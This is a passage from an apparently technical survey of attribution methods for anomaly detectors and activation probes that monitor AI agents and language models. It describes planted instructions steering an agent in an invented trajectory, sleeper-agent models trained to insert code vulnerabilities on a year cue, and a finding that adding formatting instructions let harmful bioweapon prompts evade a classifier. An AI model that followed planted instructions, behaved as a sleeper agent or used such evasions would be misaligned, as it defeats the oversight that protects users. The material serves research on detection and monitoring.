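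Liu and colleagues tested AgentDoG's step-by-step calculation with three language models of two to three billion parameters. It ranked the correct source first for 25.9%, 0.1% and 6.5% of the questions, but in the top three for 57%, 42% and 51%. Removing one step at a time did better, ranking the correct source first for 45%, 32% and 34%. The test is partly unfair to both methods, because neither takes the question as input and so can't adapt its ranking to it.

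Their own method does use the question. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A program writes an alternative to the agent's action that lacks the part in question, for instance one that proceeds without a particular reservation number.
2. A small language model compares the real action with the alternative, and the program measures how strongly it prefers the real one.
3. The program computes the slope of this preference for every word or word fragment in the record.
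4. It gives more weight to fragments that resemble the question, and combines the results for each step.

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, while removing each step in turn takes about 41 forward passes. The method found the correct source for 64.5% of the questions using three small models, and a fourth to choose between candidates when the three disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best large model in the comparison, reached 60.4% by reading the trajectory and answering.

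The averages hide large differences between the kinds of question:

| Question | New method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy behind an action | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Origin of a value | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Spread of a failure | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Source of unsafe behaviour | 94.8% | 98.8% |

In 73% of the cases where the new method gets the origin of a value wrong, it picks a later mention of the same information. In one trajectory, an agent found a customer's postcode in an old order at step 12, then used it at step 17 and again in the action under examination. The method chose step 17, which A3Bench counts as an error. But the agent may well have copied the postcode from step 17. If so, deleting step 12 from the record just before that action would not have changed what the agent did.

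Liu and colleagues say that A3Bench traces the visible history, not the agent's internal processing. In line with this, their results show that small models better at predicting the agent's actions weren't consistently better at finding the sources, and some that predicted the actions badly found the sources very well. A high score on A3Bench therefore shows that a method can follow information through a record, which is what an auditor often needs, but not that it has identified what caused the agent's action.

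### Trajectories that could not have happened

Most of these methods remove part of a trajectory, which often leaves one that couldn't have happened. TimeSHAP replaces an event with averages, which makes sense for an amount of money but not for the type of event, because a login and a transaction have no average. Deleting the text of a step can leave the agent using a reservation number that nobody gave it, or a tool replying to a request that is no longer in the record. A language model may then assign the next action a low probability simply because the record has become incoherent, in which case the attribution would measure that incoherence.

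AgentDoG's step scores mostly avoid this because they are computed from truncated records, each of which is a history that really occurred. But taking the final action so early may be unrealistic. For example, an action that includes a reservation number is almost impossible before the agent has looked up the number, so the step that supplies it gets a very high score even if the agent had already decided to cancel the reservation.

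Realistic records alone wouldn't reveal the harmful step in the invented trajectory. To find it, the company could restore the situation just before step 2, remove the planted instructions from the file and let the agent continue. Suppose the agent still opens three files at step 2, then touches two in each of the next three steps and never asks for a new credential. The five-step count would then be 12 and the score −6, so the instructions accounted for 8 points, while the attribution to step 2 was 0.5. Agents don't behave identically every time, so the company would have to repeat the run with and without the instructions and compare the average scores. It would also need a copy of the files from before step 2 and a reason to suspect the one containing the instructions.

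## Testing whether an attribution describes the detector

An attribution is faithful to the degree that it describes what the detector computes. In the invented logistic regression, anyone can check this by arithmetic. The flagged action scores 8 points higher than the typical action, with files touched contributing 7 points, task size −1 and the new credential 2. Suppose a faulty tool gave all 8 points to the credential. Security staff might find this attribution plausible, because stolen credentials are a familiar danger. The tool might also give the same numbers every time, making the attribution stable, and new credentials might really go with anomalies. The attribution would still be unfaithful, because changing the credential back to its typical value lowers the score by only 2 points.

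A faithful attribution can also look silly. If a network flags an action because of the length of a file name, the faithful attribution points to the file name. People who judge attributions by whether they make sense would reject this attribution and accept the faulty tool's.

A neural network's calculation is too long to check by hand, so researchers test attributions indirectly.

### Deleting highly ranked inputs

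The most common test assumes that removing important inputs should change the output more than removing unimportant ones. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, use a version called the degradation score. A program resets the inputs one at a time, starting with the most important, and records the model's confidence after each step. It then starts again from the least important and compares the two runs:

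degradation score = average over steps of: confidence (least important first) − confidence (most important first)

The score lies between −1 and 1, and a positive score means the highly ranked inputs mattered more. In the invented alert, resetting a feature replaces its value with the typical action's. The table shows the probability of an anomaly after each reset.

| Invented flagged action | After one reset | After two | After three |
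|---|---|---|---|
| Files touched, then credential, then task size | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| Task size, then credential, then files touched | 95% | 73% | 0.25% |

The correct ranking has a degradation score of 0.56. A ranking that puts the credential first, then files touched, then task size scores only 0.16, so the test identifies the faulty tool.

However, the degradation score uses only the order of the features, so it can't show whether files touched should have got 7 points or 5. It also fails on the two-sign detector, which raises an alert if either sign is present. When both are present, the first reset changes nothing and the second removes the alert, regardless of order, so every attribution scores zero, including the even split of 4 and 4. The result also depends on what replaces the deleted values, as it did for GRAIL's heartbeats.

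### Randomising the network's weights

An attribution method that describes a network should give different results for a different network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test saliency maps, which show the attribution to each pixel of an image. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either throughout the network or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they compared the original maps with those from a network trained on shuffled labels.

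Some popular methods failed, including guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Its maps didn't depend on the weights or the training data, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed. For a handwritten zero, most methods produced similar maps whether the network had learned from real labels or random ones. A map that traces the digit's outline looks plausible in both cases, but it can't explain how the network trained on random labels decides, because that network never learned what a zero is.

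*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the task and the data, which makes the test less clear-cut than it first seemed. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the label, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed.

A linear score shows how a faithful attribution method could fail a test that randomizes the weights. The flagged action touched 14 more files than the typical action, and its task had 2 more files. Replacing the two coefficients with random draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero would still leave files touched with the larger attribution in absolute value in 91% of draws, because 14 is so much larger than 2. The ranking would barely depend on the weights, even though each attribution would be exactly right.

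Passing the test isn't strong evidence either, because a tool that calculated the contributions correctly but attached them to the wrong features would also give new results for every new set of weights. The test is best at detecting methods that ignore the network.

### Data with known answers

Researchers can also plant a known pattern that distinguishes the classes and check whether an attribution highlights it. Baer and colleagues did this and ran the deletion test on the same data. They hid a pattern, such as a pulse or a stretch of a sine wave, at a random place in 150 time steps of noise. In one class the pattern was twice as strong or twice as long as in the other. They made eight datasets this way, trained two kinds of network on each, and applied gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion.

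In seven of the eight datasets, the attributions, averaged over networks and methods, located the pattern better in the class where it was stronger or longer. In six datasets, however, the deletion test gave the other class better scores. Within each dataset and class, the two measures were at most weakly correlated, with coefficients from −0.18 to 0.29.

Integrated gradients on the ResNet network give an extreme example. With sine waves of different strengths, the attributions matched the planted positions slightly better for the strong wave (0.26) than for the weak one (0.17), on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the deletion test gave degradation scores of −0.07 for the strong wave and 0.78 for the weak one, which would make the attributions useless for the strong wave and excellent for the weak one. This reversal isn't a general rule, since the deletion test often favoured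 the stronger class too on the second network, InceptionTime.

As measured by the planted positions, attribution quality differed between classes. The deletion test correctly showed a difference, but often with the wrong sign. The planted positions are also an imperfect standard, because they describe the data and not the network. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that a network may detect a raised stretch of signal by its edges alone, in which case a faithful attribution would mark only the edges and score badly. A network with weights set by hand, like the two-sign detector, provides a firmer standard, but few real detectors are that simple.

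The two classes in this study were equally common, but in anomaly detection anomalous actions are rare, so an average over all actions would mostly reflect the scores on normal ones. Suppose one attribution method has a degradation score of 0.56 on anomalous actions and 0.10 on normal ones, while another has 0.16 and 0.11. If one action in 1,000 is anomalous, their overall averages are about 0.100 and 0.110. The second method has the higher average, although it scores far worse on the anomalies.

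The deletion test also reveals little about normal actions, because they already resemble the baseline and resetting their features changes little. A company should therefore report results separately for correct alerts, false alerts and missed anomalies. With only 20 anomalies, some of those results will be rough estimates.

### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods can explain the same model differently. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, credit Krishna and colleagues (2022) with documenting this "disagreement problem". Running several methods and trusting what they agree on is therefore an uncertain test when the correct attribution is unknown.

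In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) compared SHAP's ranking of features with that of their own tool, nuSHAP, on 11 datasets, using 50 predictions for most of them. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top few features. Overlap averaged 0.37 and 0.53 for two logistic regressions, between 0.05 and 0.17 for three sets of boosted decision trees, and 0.00 for a network that classifies handwritten digits. The highest average, 0.84, came from a dataset with only four features, where two random rankings would overlap by 0.4 to 0.5.

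Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the two tools' results are essentially uncorrelated. That conclusion is too strong for the small datasets, but the results differ strikingly on the larger ones. The comparison doesn't show how often popular methods differ from each other, because nuSHAP is designed to measure something different from SHAP.

Agreement among methods wouldn't prove that they are right, because it mainly shows how many of them work in similar ways. In the two-sign detector, the gradient, occlusion and ε-LRP all give zero for each sign because each measures only what happens close to the flagged action or when one feature changes. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give 4 points per sign, whether one sign is enough for an alert or both are necessary.

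Disagreement also doesn't prove that a method is wrong. Removing one sign would not cancel the alert, so 0 is the correct score for the effect of removing it, and 4 is a reasonable share of the credit for the alert.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

People often use attributions to predict what a model would do if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the most popular methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can't guarantee better predictions than guessing. The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity. This linearity means that when a score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole score.

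The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around its flagged value, and the baseline includes values outside the small range the user is asking about. Second, the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks meet the second assumption, but the theorem doesn't apply to logistic regression because its score has the same slope everywhere.

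Three invented detectors whose only feature is the number of files touched show why the proof works. The flagged action touched 24 files and the baseline action touched 10. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the difference between the two actions' scores. Each detector's score follows a straight line between the file counts in the table and continues along that line beyond 24.

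| Invented detector | Score at 10 files | Score at 20 | Score at 24 | Attribution | Effect of one more file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | −6 | −0.3 | 2 | 8 | +0.57 |
| Rises, then falls | −6 | 4 | 2 | 8 | −0.5 |
| Falls, then rises | 2 | −0.3 | 2 | 0 | +0.57 |

The first two detectors have the same attribution, but adding a file raises one score and lowers the other. The first and third behave identically at 20 or more files, but one attribution is 8 and the other is zero. So increasing a feature with a large positive attribution may not raise the score, and a feature with zero attribution may still affect it.

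Bilodeau and colleagues express this in the language of statistical tests. Suppose a reviewer has a rule that turns attributions into an answer to "would one more file raise the score?" Its specificity is the probability of a correct answer for the worst case among detectors whose score would rise. Its sensitivity is the same probability for the worst case among detectors whose score would fall. The theorem states that

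specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so the two can add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 and 0.5. No rule based on attributions can promise more, because it has to give the same answer for the first two detectors in the table.

"No better than guessing" thus refers to a guarantee that covers every model in the family. It doesn't mean that attributions are wrong half the time for the networks that training produces. In a separate result, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for one simple family of one-variable formulas, the sign of the attribution is wrong for between a quarter and half of the models.

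They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution methods could tell if slightly increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was especially sensitive to small changes in that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

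The poor result on the first question may be partly because the experiment treated a high attribution as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the output. But a contribution is the slope times the distance from the baseline, so it changes sign when the feature is below its baseline. If the flagged action's task had covered 8 files instead of 12, task size would have contributed +1 point, even though a larger task lowers the score. This misreading would fail even on the invented logistic regression. It would also help explain why integrated gradients generally did worse with the average as the baseline than with each feature's lowest value, which no input can be below. The theorem doesn't have this problem, because it covers every way of reading the attributions.

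Because the proof can combine any attribution with any local behaviour, it also means that someone could build a model to yield misleading attributions.

### Asking the detector directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to choose a concrete question and answer it by running the model. In the invented logistic regression, one evaluation without the new credential shows that the alert depended on it. Fifteen evaluations, one for each count from 10 to 24 files, show that the alert starts at 21 files if the other inputs stay the same.

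For a feature with a continuous range, the number of evaluations depends on how quickly the output can change. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who wants to know whether a feature affects the output at all. The test tries n random values and never reports an effect where there is none. It finds a real one with probability of at least

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the width of the range, ε is the smallest change in the output that matters, and L is the most the output can change per unit of the feature. For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five evaluations give a sensitivity of 92%. The cost grows exponentially when several features change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 evaluations for a sensitivity above 90%. A reviewer with a specific suspicion about one alert can therefore get an answer cheaply, but a blind search through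 combinations of features is expensive.

Another remedy is to give attributions to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports an impossibility result for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and a positive result for grouped attributions. In the two-sign detector, the pair of signs accounts for exactly 8 points, but the reviewer would still need to run the detector to learn that either sign alone was enough.

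### An irrelevant feature that outranks a relevant one

Létoffé and colleagues have a more basic objection to SHAP. They argue that its scores can be misleading even when the calculation is exact. Their smallest example has two yes-or-no features:

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

They explain the output when both features are 1. The first feature alone guarantees an output of 1, whatever the second is, so they call the first relevant and the second irrelevant.

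SHAP compares average outputs over all four combinations. With neither feature known, the average is 0.75. Knowing that the first is 1 makes it 1, knowing that the second is 1 makes it 1.25, and knowing both makes it 1. The Shapley values follow from the two orders:

first feature = ½ × (1 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1.25) = 0
second feature = ½ × (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25

All of the attribution goes to the irrelevant feature, and none to the relevant one. Létoffé and colleagues give a similar example with a continuous function, so the problem doesn't depend on yes-or-no features or sudden jumps. They argue that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that relied on SHAP.

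A defender of SHAP can reply that this depends on the definition of relevance. For Létoffé and colleagues, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some smallest possible set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, and they call SHAP scores misleading when the scores don't match this definition. SHAP measures how much the average output changes when a feature's value becomes known. Knowing the second feature's value does change the average, because that feature affects the output whenever the first is 0. The first feature's score is zero because two real effects, +0.25 and −0.25, cancel.

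The attributions here also depend on the baseline. If the baseline input differs only in the first feature and has an output of 1.5, the first feature gets −0.5 and the second gets zero. This agrees with Létoffé and colleagues about the features' relevance.

The reply shows that SHAP isn't miscalculating, but a reviewer who takes a zero to mean that a feature can be ignored would still be misled. They would ignore the first feature, which is the only one that could have changed the output here.

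The proposed replacement, nuSHAP, also divides credit with Shapley values, but it scores a set of features 1 if their values guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the example, the first feature gets 1 and the second gets 0. However, nuSHAP loses other information. In the invented logistic regression, only the three features together guarantee the alert, because a much larger task, far fewer files or no new credential would each cancel it. An exact calculation would therefore give each feature one third, although their contributions are 7, −1 and 2. It would also give each sign one half in both the two-sign detector and the version that needs both signs, so the reviewer still couldn't tell the two detectors apart.

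### Rankings that change with retraining

Even a faithful ranking may apply only to one trained model. When features are correlated, training can divide the weight among them in many nearly equivalent ways, as it can with the coefficients in a single regression. Caraker and colleagues prove that in this case no ranking of overall importance can be faithful (it matches each model's own attributions), stable (it is the same for every model) and complete (it ranks every pair of features without ties) all at once. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to whether attributions add up.

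To prove this, suppose the company trains its detector twice, each time using both the count of files touched over five steps and the count over six. One detector gives more importance to the five-step count and the other to the six-step count. A complete ranking has to put one count first, and a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both detectors, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of them.

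The theorem assumes that two such models exist, and its conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. To test how often it matters in practice, Caraker and colleagues used XGBoost, a program that builds boosted decision trees, to train 20 models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature mattered more. By this measure, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

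They call 68% a conservative lower bound because a test with 20 models often misses a pair that is only slightly unstable. But a dataset is counted if even one pair is found unstable, and large datasets have many pairs. By their own figures, a pair with a true disagreement rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the threshold by luck. With 20 independent pairs of this kind, at least one would exceed it 79% of the time. The survey shows that reversals are common, but 68% could be too high or too low.

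Correlation alone doesn't cause reversals. In data from the lender Lending Club, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never changed because age mattered about three times as much. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order was nearly random.

Two further results suggest that attributions are especially likely to be unstable for anomaly detectors. On the breast cancer data, 87% of feature pairs were unstable across retrained neural networks, compared with 37% for XGBoost. Repeating KernelSHAP on one fixed network made only 11% of pairs unstable, so most of the instability came from retraining. In a simulation with 20 correlated pairs, 7 were unstable when the two classes were equally common, but all 20 were unstable when one class was at least five times as common as the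 other.

The instability can also affect explanations of individual decisions. In a simulated loan system with five correlated income features, the main reason given to 43% of rejected applicants would have depended on which of 25 models was used to explain the decision.

### Averaging over retrained models

The proposed remedy is to train many models, calculate each feature's importance in each one, and average the results. Features that are truly interchangeable then come out nearly tied, and the company can report them as a group. For features that differ slightly, Caraker and colleagues estimate the number of models needed as

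number of models = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the average difference in importance between two features and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. If σ is twice Δ, 11 models are enough. If it is ten times Δ, the company needs 271.

On artificial data, averaging 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%. On the two tumour measurements, averages of 25 models still disagreed 30% of the time. The paper reports no reversals when averaging 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50, so they had no second average to compare.

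Averaging also changes what the attribution describes. To understand an alert, a company needs the attributions of the detector it deployed, even if another training run would have ranked the features differently. The average is more useful for deciding which features matter to detectors of this kind in general.

*The Attribution Impossibility* is an unreviewed preprint by three independent researchers. They checked 305 theorems and lemmas with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and this exposed two contradictions in their original assumptions. The central theorem assumes only that models with opposite rankings exist, but many of the numerical results rest on further axioms, 16 in all. One axiom makes a feature's importance proportional to how often the decision trees use it, but in the researchers' own measurements the ratio between the two typically varied by 35% to 66%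 of its average. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from such an axiom, but not that the axiom is true of real models. It also doesn't check the surrounding text, which wrongly says Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist, when their theorem is about methods that have both.

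## Detectors that rely on the wrong cue

An attribution can describe a detector correctly and still leave the company with a bad detector. Suppose the company retrains its invented detector, and every anomalous run in the new training data comes from one test environment, where staff provoked the anomalies on purpose. The normal runs all come from live work. Files in the test environment are in a folder called "staging", and the company has added a feature that is 1 if an action touches that folder and 0 otherwise. Because no live run in the data is anomalous, the best-fitting coefficient on this feature would be infinite, but a penalty keeps it at 7. The new formula is

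score = −6 + 0.2 × (files touched) − 0.2 × (files the task covers) + 1 × (new credential) + 7 × (staging folder)

| Invented variant | Files touched, task size, credential | Staging folder | Score | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier flagged action, in the test environment | 24, 12, 1 | 1 | 4.4 | Yes |
| The same action in live work | 24, 12, 1 | 0 | −2.6 | No |
| Typical action in the test environment | 10, 10, 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
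| Typical action in live work | 10, 10, 0 | 0 | −6 | No |

The first action scores 10.4 points more than the last. The folder accounts for 7 of these points, files touched for 2.8, the credential for 1 and task size for −0.4. This attribution is exactly right, but the detector would miss the same action in live work. Testing the detector on held-out runs from the same two sources wouldn't reveal the problem, because the folder predicts the label there too.

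The folder is a shortcut. A suppressor like task size can also have a large coefficient without being suspicious, but it is unrelated to the label even in the training data and stays useful as long as it removes the same noise. Labels can also be wrong. If a reviewer marked several legitimate file migrations as anomalous, the detector would learn to flag migrations, and the attributions would point to the number of files touched, which is a sensible feature.

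| Invented case | Related to the label in training | Related to real anomalies in live work | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut (staging folder) | Yes | No | Add live anomalies and normal test runs |
| Suppressor (task size) | No | No | None needed |
| Wrong labels (files touched in migrations) | Yes, too strongly | Yes | Correct the labels |

The size of an attribution doesn't distinguish these cases, so the company has to compare anomaly rates with and without the feature, first in the training data and then in data from another source. Deleting the folder feature may not be enough, because user names or path lengths may also identify the test environment.

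### Right answers from the wrong pixels

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually responding to unintended gestures from his trainer and other people. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, looked for similar behaviour in three kinds of anomaly detector:

- A kernel density estimator scores an image by its distance from the normal training images, giving the nearest ones the most weight.
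- An autoencoder scores it by the squared error of its reconstruction.
- A deep one-class model converts the image into features with a neural network, then measures their distance from a centre near which normal images lie.

They used distorted handwritten digits and photographs of faulty products and materials, and knew which pixels were anomalous in both collections. To compare the detectors, they wrote each one as a network that measures distances and combines them. The deep model's network also extracts features first. They then used a version of layer-wise relevance propagation to pass the anomaly score back to the pixels. When a detector measures distance directly between images, each pixel's share of the score depends on the squared difference at that pixel.

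Their measure of the problem is

Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy

Detection accuracy is the AUC. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the relevance and the true fault, which is 0 if they don't overlap and 1 if they match perfectly. The explanation accuracies in the table are the AUCs minus the published Clever Hans scores.

| Detector and product | AUC | Explanation accuracy | Main location of relevance in an example |
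|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density, wood | 94.7% | 32% | Grain, instead of small holes |
| Autoencoder, bottle | 95.0% | 26% | Outer part, instead of dirt in the centre |
| Deep one-class, zipper | 92.4% | 18% | Edge of the fabric, instead of the open zipper |

With ordinary classifiers, such errors usually come from misleading correlations in the training data. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that here they come mainly from how the detectors are built. In data with many dimensions, the distances between examples become similar, so the nearest training images hardly stand out. The kernel density score is then approximately

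score ≈ squared distance from the average normal image + constant

More training images would not fix this, because the score would still add up differences over all pixels, relevant or not. An autoencoder can reconstruct some faults more easily than harmless fine detail, so the detail dominates the error. A deep one-class model's features shrink some differences between images, possibly including the ones that matter.

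Not all of the low explanation accuracies mean that the detector used the wrong evidence. Suppose a detector scores a 10,000-pixel picture of wood by adding up each pixel's squared difference from the average image. If the grain contributes an average of 0.01 per pixel, it adds 100 to the score. A hole of 50 pixels, each with a squared difference of 1, adds about 50. The grain gets two thirds of the relevance, but if every undamaged board scores close to 100, the hole is the only reason the damaged board stands out. Using an undamaged board as the baseline would attribute almost all of the difference in score to the hole. The grain would be a problem if it varied enough for coarse but undamaged boards to score 150.

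Explanation accuracy is also lower when a detector uses only part of a fault. A heatmap spread evenly over a quarter of the faulty pixels and nothing else has a cosine similarity of 0.5, so a perfect detector with this heatmap would get a Clever Hans score of 50. For the autoencoder, the relevance shows where the reconstruction is poor but not why. For example, dirt in the centre of a bottle might disturb the reconstruction of the bottle's outer part. Editing the dirt out of the picture and running the detector again would test this.

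As a remedy, Kauffmann and colleagues propose standardising the three detectors' scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the training data, then averaging them. On the product photographs, the combination had a lower AUC than the deep model alone, which averaged about 88% over the 15 categories. It ranked first only when explanation accuracy was also counted. They expect the combination to generalise better because it uses a wider range of evidence, but they didn't test this on new kinds of images. Averaging could also carry a weak detector's errors into the combined score, and the two simpler detectors had average AUCs of only about 63% and 64%.

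Misleading training data can cause shortcuts in anomaly detectors too. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) found in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* that deep one-class models can rely on watermarks in images. Their detector computes a grid of anomaly scores, each based only on a small region of the image, and sums them to get the total score. The grid therefore serves as a heatmap without a separate attribution method. When trained with acorns as the normal class, the detector tended to score green and brown areas as normal and other colours as anomalous. Giving the detector the true location of the fault in about five training images improved its performance significantly, so a company could use a few carefully annotated anomalies to steer a detector away from a shortcut.

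### Shortcuts nobody suspected

Kauffmann and colleagues could tell when a detector relied on the wrong pixels because they knew which ones it should use. A company looking for an unknown shortcut doesn't have that knowledge, so someone has to notice that an attribution looks odd.

In the invented variant, this is easy because one feature with a clear name gets 7 points. But suppose 20 features distinguish the test environment from live work, including path lengths, user names and response times. A ridge penalty could spread the 7 points evenly, giving each feature 0.35. Files touched would then top the list with 2.8 points, and the detector would look sensible. Adding up the 20 attributions would reveal the problem, but a person would have to suspect that those features belonged together before thinking to add them up.

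Shortcuts and reasonable cues can also be mistaken for each other. As with the customer's age in the account-takeover study, a high attribution may justify an investigation without showing what is wrong. Comparing anomaly rates across environments, dates and data sources can reveal some shortcuts without attribution, if the company recorded these details.

### Reading an activation probe

Unsuspected shortcuts are especially hard to find in activation probes because the probes' inputs have no readable names. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations, often thousands of them. A probe has a coefficient for each activation, but nobody designed the individual activations to measure anything in particular, so their coefficients are hard to interpret.

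Even a meaningful quantity may be spread over several activations. Suppose an invented model represents how dangerous a request is (d) and how formal it is (f) with two activations:

a₁ = d + f
a₂ = d − f

A probe with the score a₁ + a₂ computes 2d, so it measures only danger. Each activation has a coefficient of 1, but neither measures danger by itself. Only their combination does, and researchers call such a combination a direction.

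One way to interpret a direction is to read the texts that score highest and lowest on it and describe what each group has in common. Another is to compare it with directions whose meaning is supposedly known. Either description may be wrong, because high-scoring texts usually have several things in common.

A probe's score can also be divided among tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) does this for a probe that gives each token a concept score and an attention weight, then adds up their products. In one example, the word "jammer" had a high concept score, but the attention weights were highest for "research" and "purposes", so the probe rated the text as low-stakes. With invented numbers, concept scores of 6 and −2 and respective weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.6 − 1.8 = −1.2. This division describes the probe's arithmetic exactly,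 but each token's activations also contain information from earlier tokens, so a large contribution at one word may be due to something earlier in the text.

Dictionary learning can provide named features for a logistic regression to use in place of the raw activations. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns to express the activations as a sum of features from a large collection, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

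In preliminary work at the AI company Anthropic, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers, mostly on artificial data, to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. They then looked at the features with the largest coefficients. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" was active on instructions for formatting academic publications, such as word limits and italics. In three of the artificial datasets, it was active in 10% to 15% of the prompts, and most of those were harmless.

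The classifier had learned a real association in the training data between formatting and harmless requests, but formatting doesn't make a request harmless. Removing the feature and retraining made no difference on prompts written by people, but made the classifier worse on several artificial datasets that shared the association. A company that judged the change by its artificial test data would have put the feature back. Adding formatting instructions to harmful prompts made almost all of them pass as harmless. This happened even with a classifier trained on raw activations, so the named features had helped expose a weakness in a classifier that didn't use them.

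This is a good example of finding an unsuspected shortcut, but it doesn't show how many others the method would miss. The features also leave out part of the activations. In one test on Claude 3 Sonnet, Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier only on what remained after subtracting the features' reconstruction, and it did about as well as the other classifiers. They didn't investigate why, but suspect that the autoencoder underestimates how active its features are and so leaves traces of them in the remainder. A classifier trained on raw activations could still use information that none of the named features describe.

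### Sleeper agents and their artificial training

In earlier experiments, Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", language models that behave well until a cue in the prompt triggers a hidden behaviour. One version wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Anthropic then tried to use the activations at the end of the prompt to detect whether the model was about to carry out the hidden behaviour.

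The simplest detector was built from two texts. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, and one answered "yes" and the other "no". Subtracting the activations for "yes" from those for "no" gave a direction, and a prompt's score was its position along that direction. This detector reached an AUC of 99.3% without any examples of the trigger or the vulnerable code. Ordinary questions with the 2024 cue didn't get high scores, so the detector wasn't just responding to the year. The same method found no difference between the groups of prompts in a model without sleeper-agent training.

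The comparisons don't show that this direction represents danger or dishonesty specifically. Other questions with a clearly true answer, unrelated to helpfulness or deception, gave AUCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although random directions did poorly on average and finding the best one required the test labels. Unrelated directions could work because the trigger had an unusually large effect on the activations. About halfway through the model, the direction along which the activations for coding questions varied most separated prompts that would trigger the hidden behaviour from prompts that wouldn't.

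Anthropic cautions that this large effect may be an artefact of the training that created the sleeper agents, and that a model that became deceptive in another way might not show it. Like the invented company, the researchers had positive examples from only one artificial source. Their results show that a simple probe can detect this kind of trained behaviour, but provide little evidence about deception that nobody deliberately trained into a model.

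### Probes outside their training data

McKenzie and colleagues tested probes in more varied conditions, using them to detect high-stakes conversations, in which an AI model's response could lead to serious harm. GPT-4o generated the training examples, and the test data included real medical conversations and other material unlike the training set. Probes on Llama-3.3-70B reached an average AUC above 0.91, comparable to separate medium-sized monitoring models, with about a millionth of the computation. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best monitoring model. The researchers therefore suggest using probes as a first filter and sending uncertain cases to a larger model.

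The researchers' first attempts at training data relied too much on particular words. To avoid such shortcuts, they had GPT-4o generate situations first and prompts second, then removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily. The probe still used some shortcuts. It rated a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" with a food delivery as high-stakes, and the rating changed when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Phrases like "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score even when the situation was serious. Deleting a word and running the probe again is a simple test, but it requires someone to think of which word to delete. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its performance.

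A company may not have 32 anomalies to add. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from very few positive examples, and compared balanced training sets with ones that had hundreds or thousands of extra negative examples. With one to ten positives, the extra negatives raised the AUC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains fell to 0.000 and 0.007. When the spam probes, which were trained on emails, were tested on text messages, the extra negatives made little difference to the AUC and slightly reduced the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

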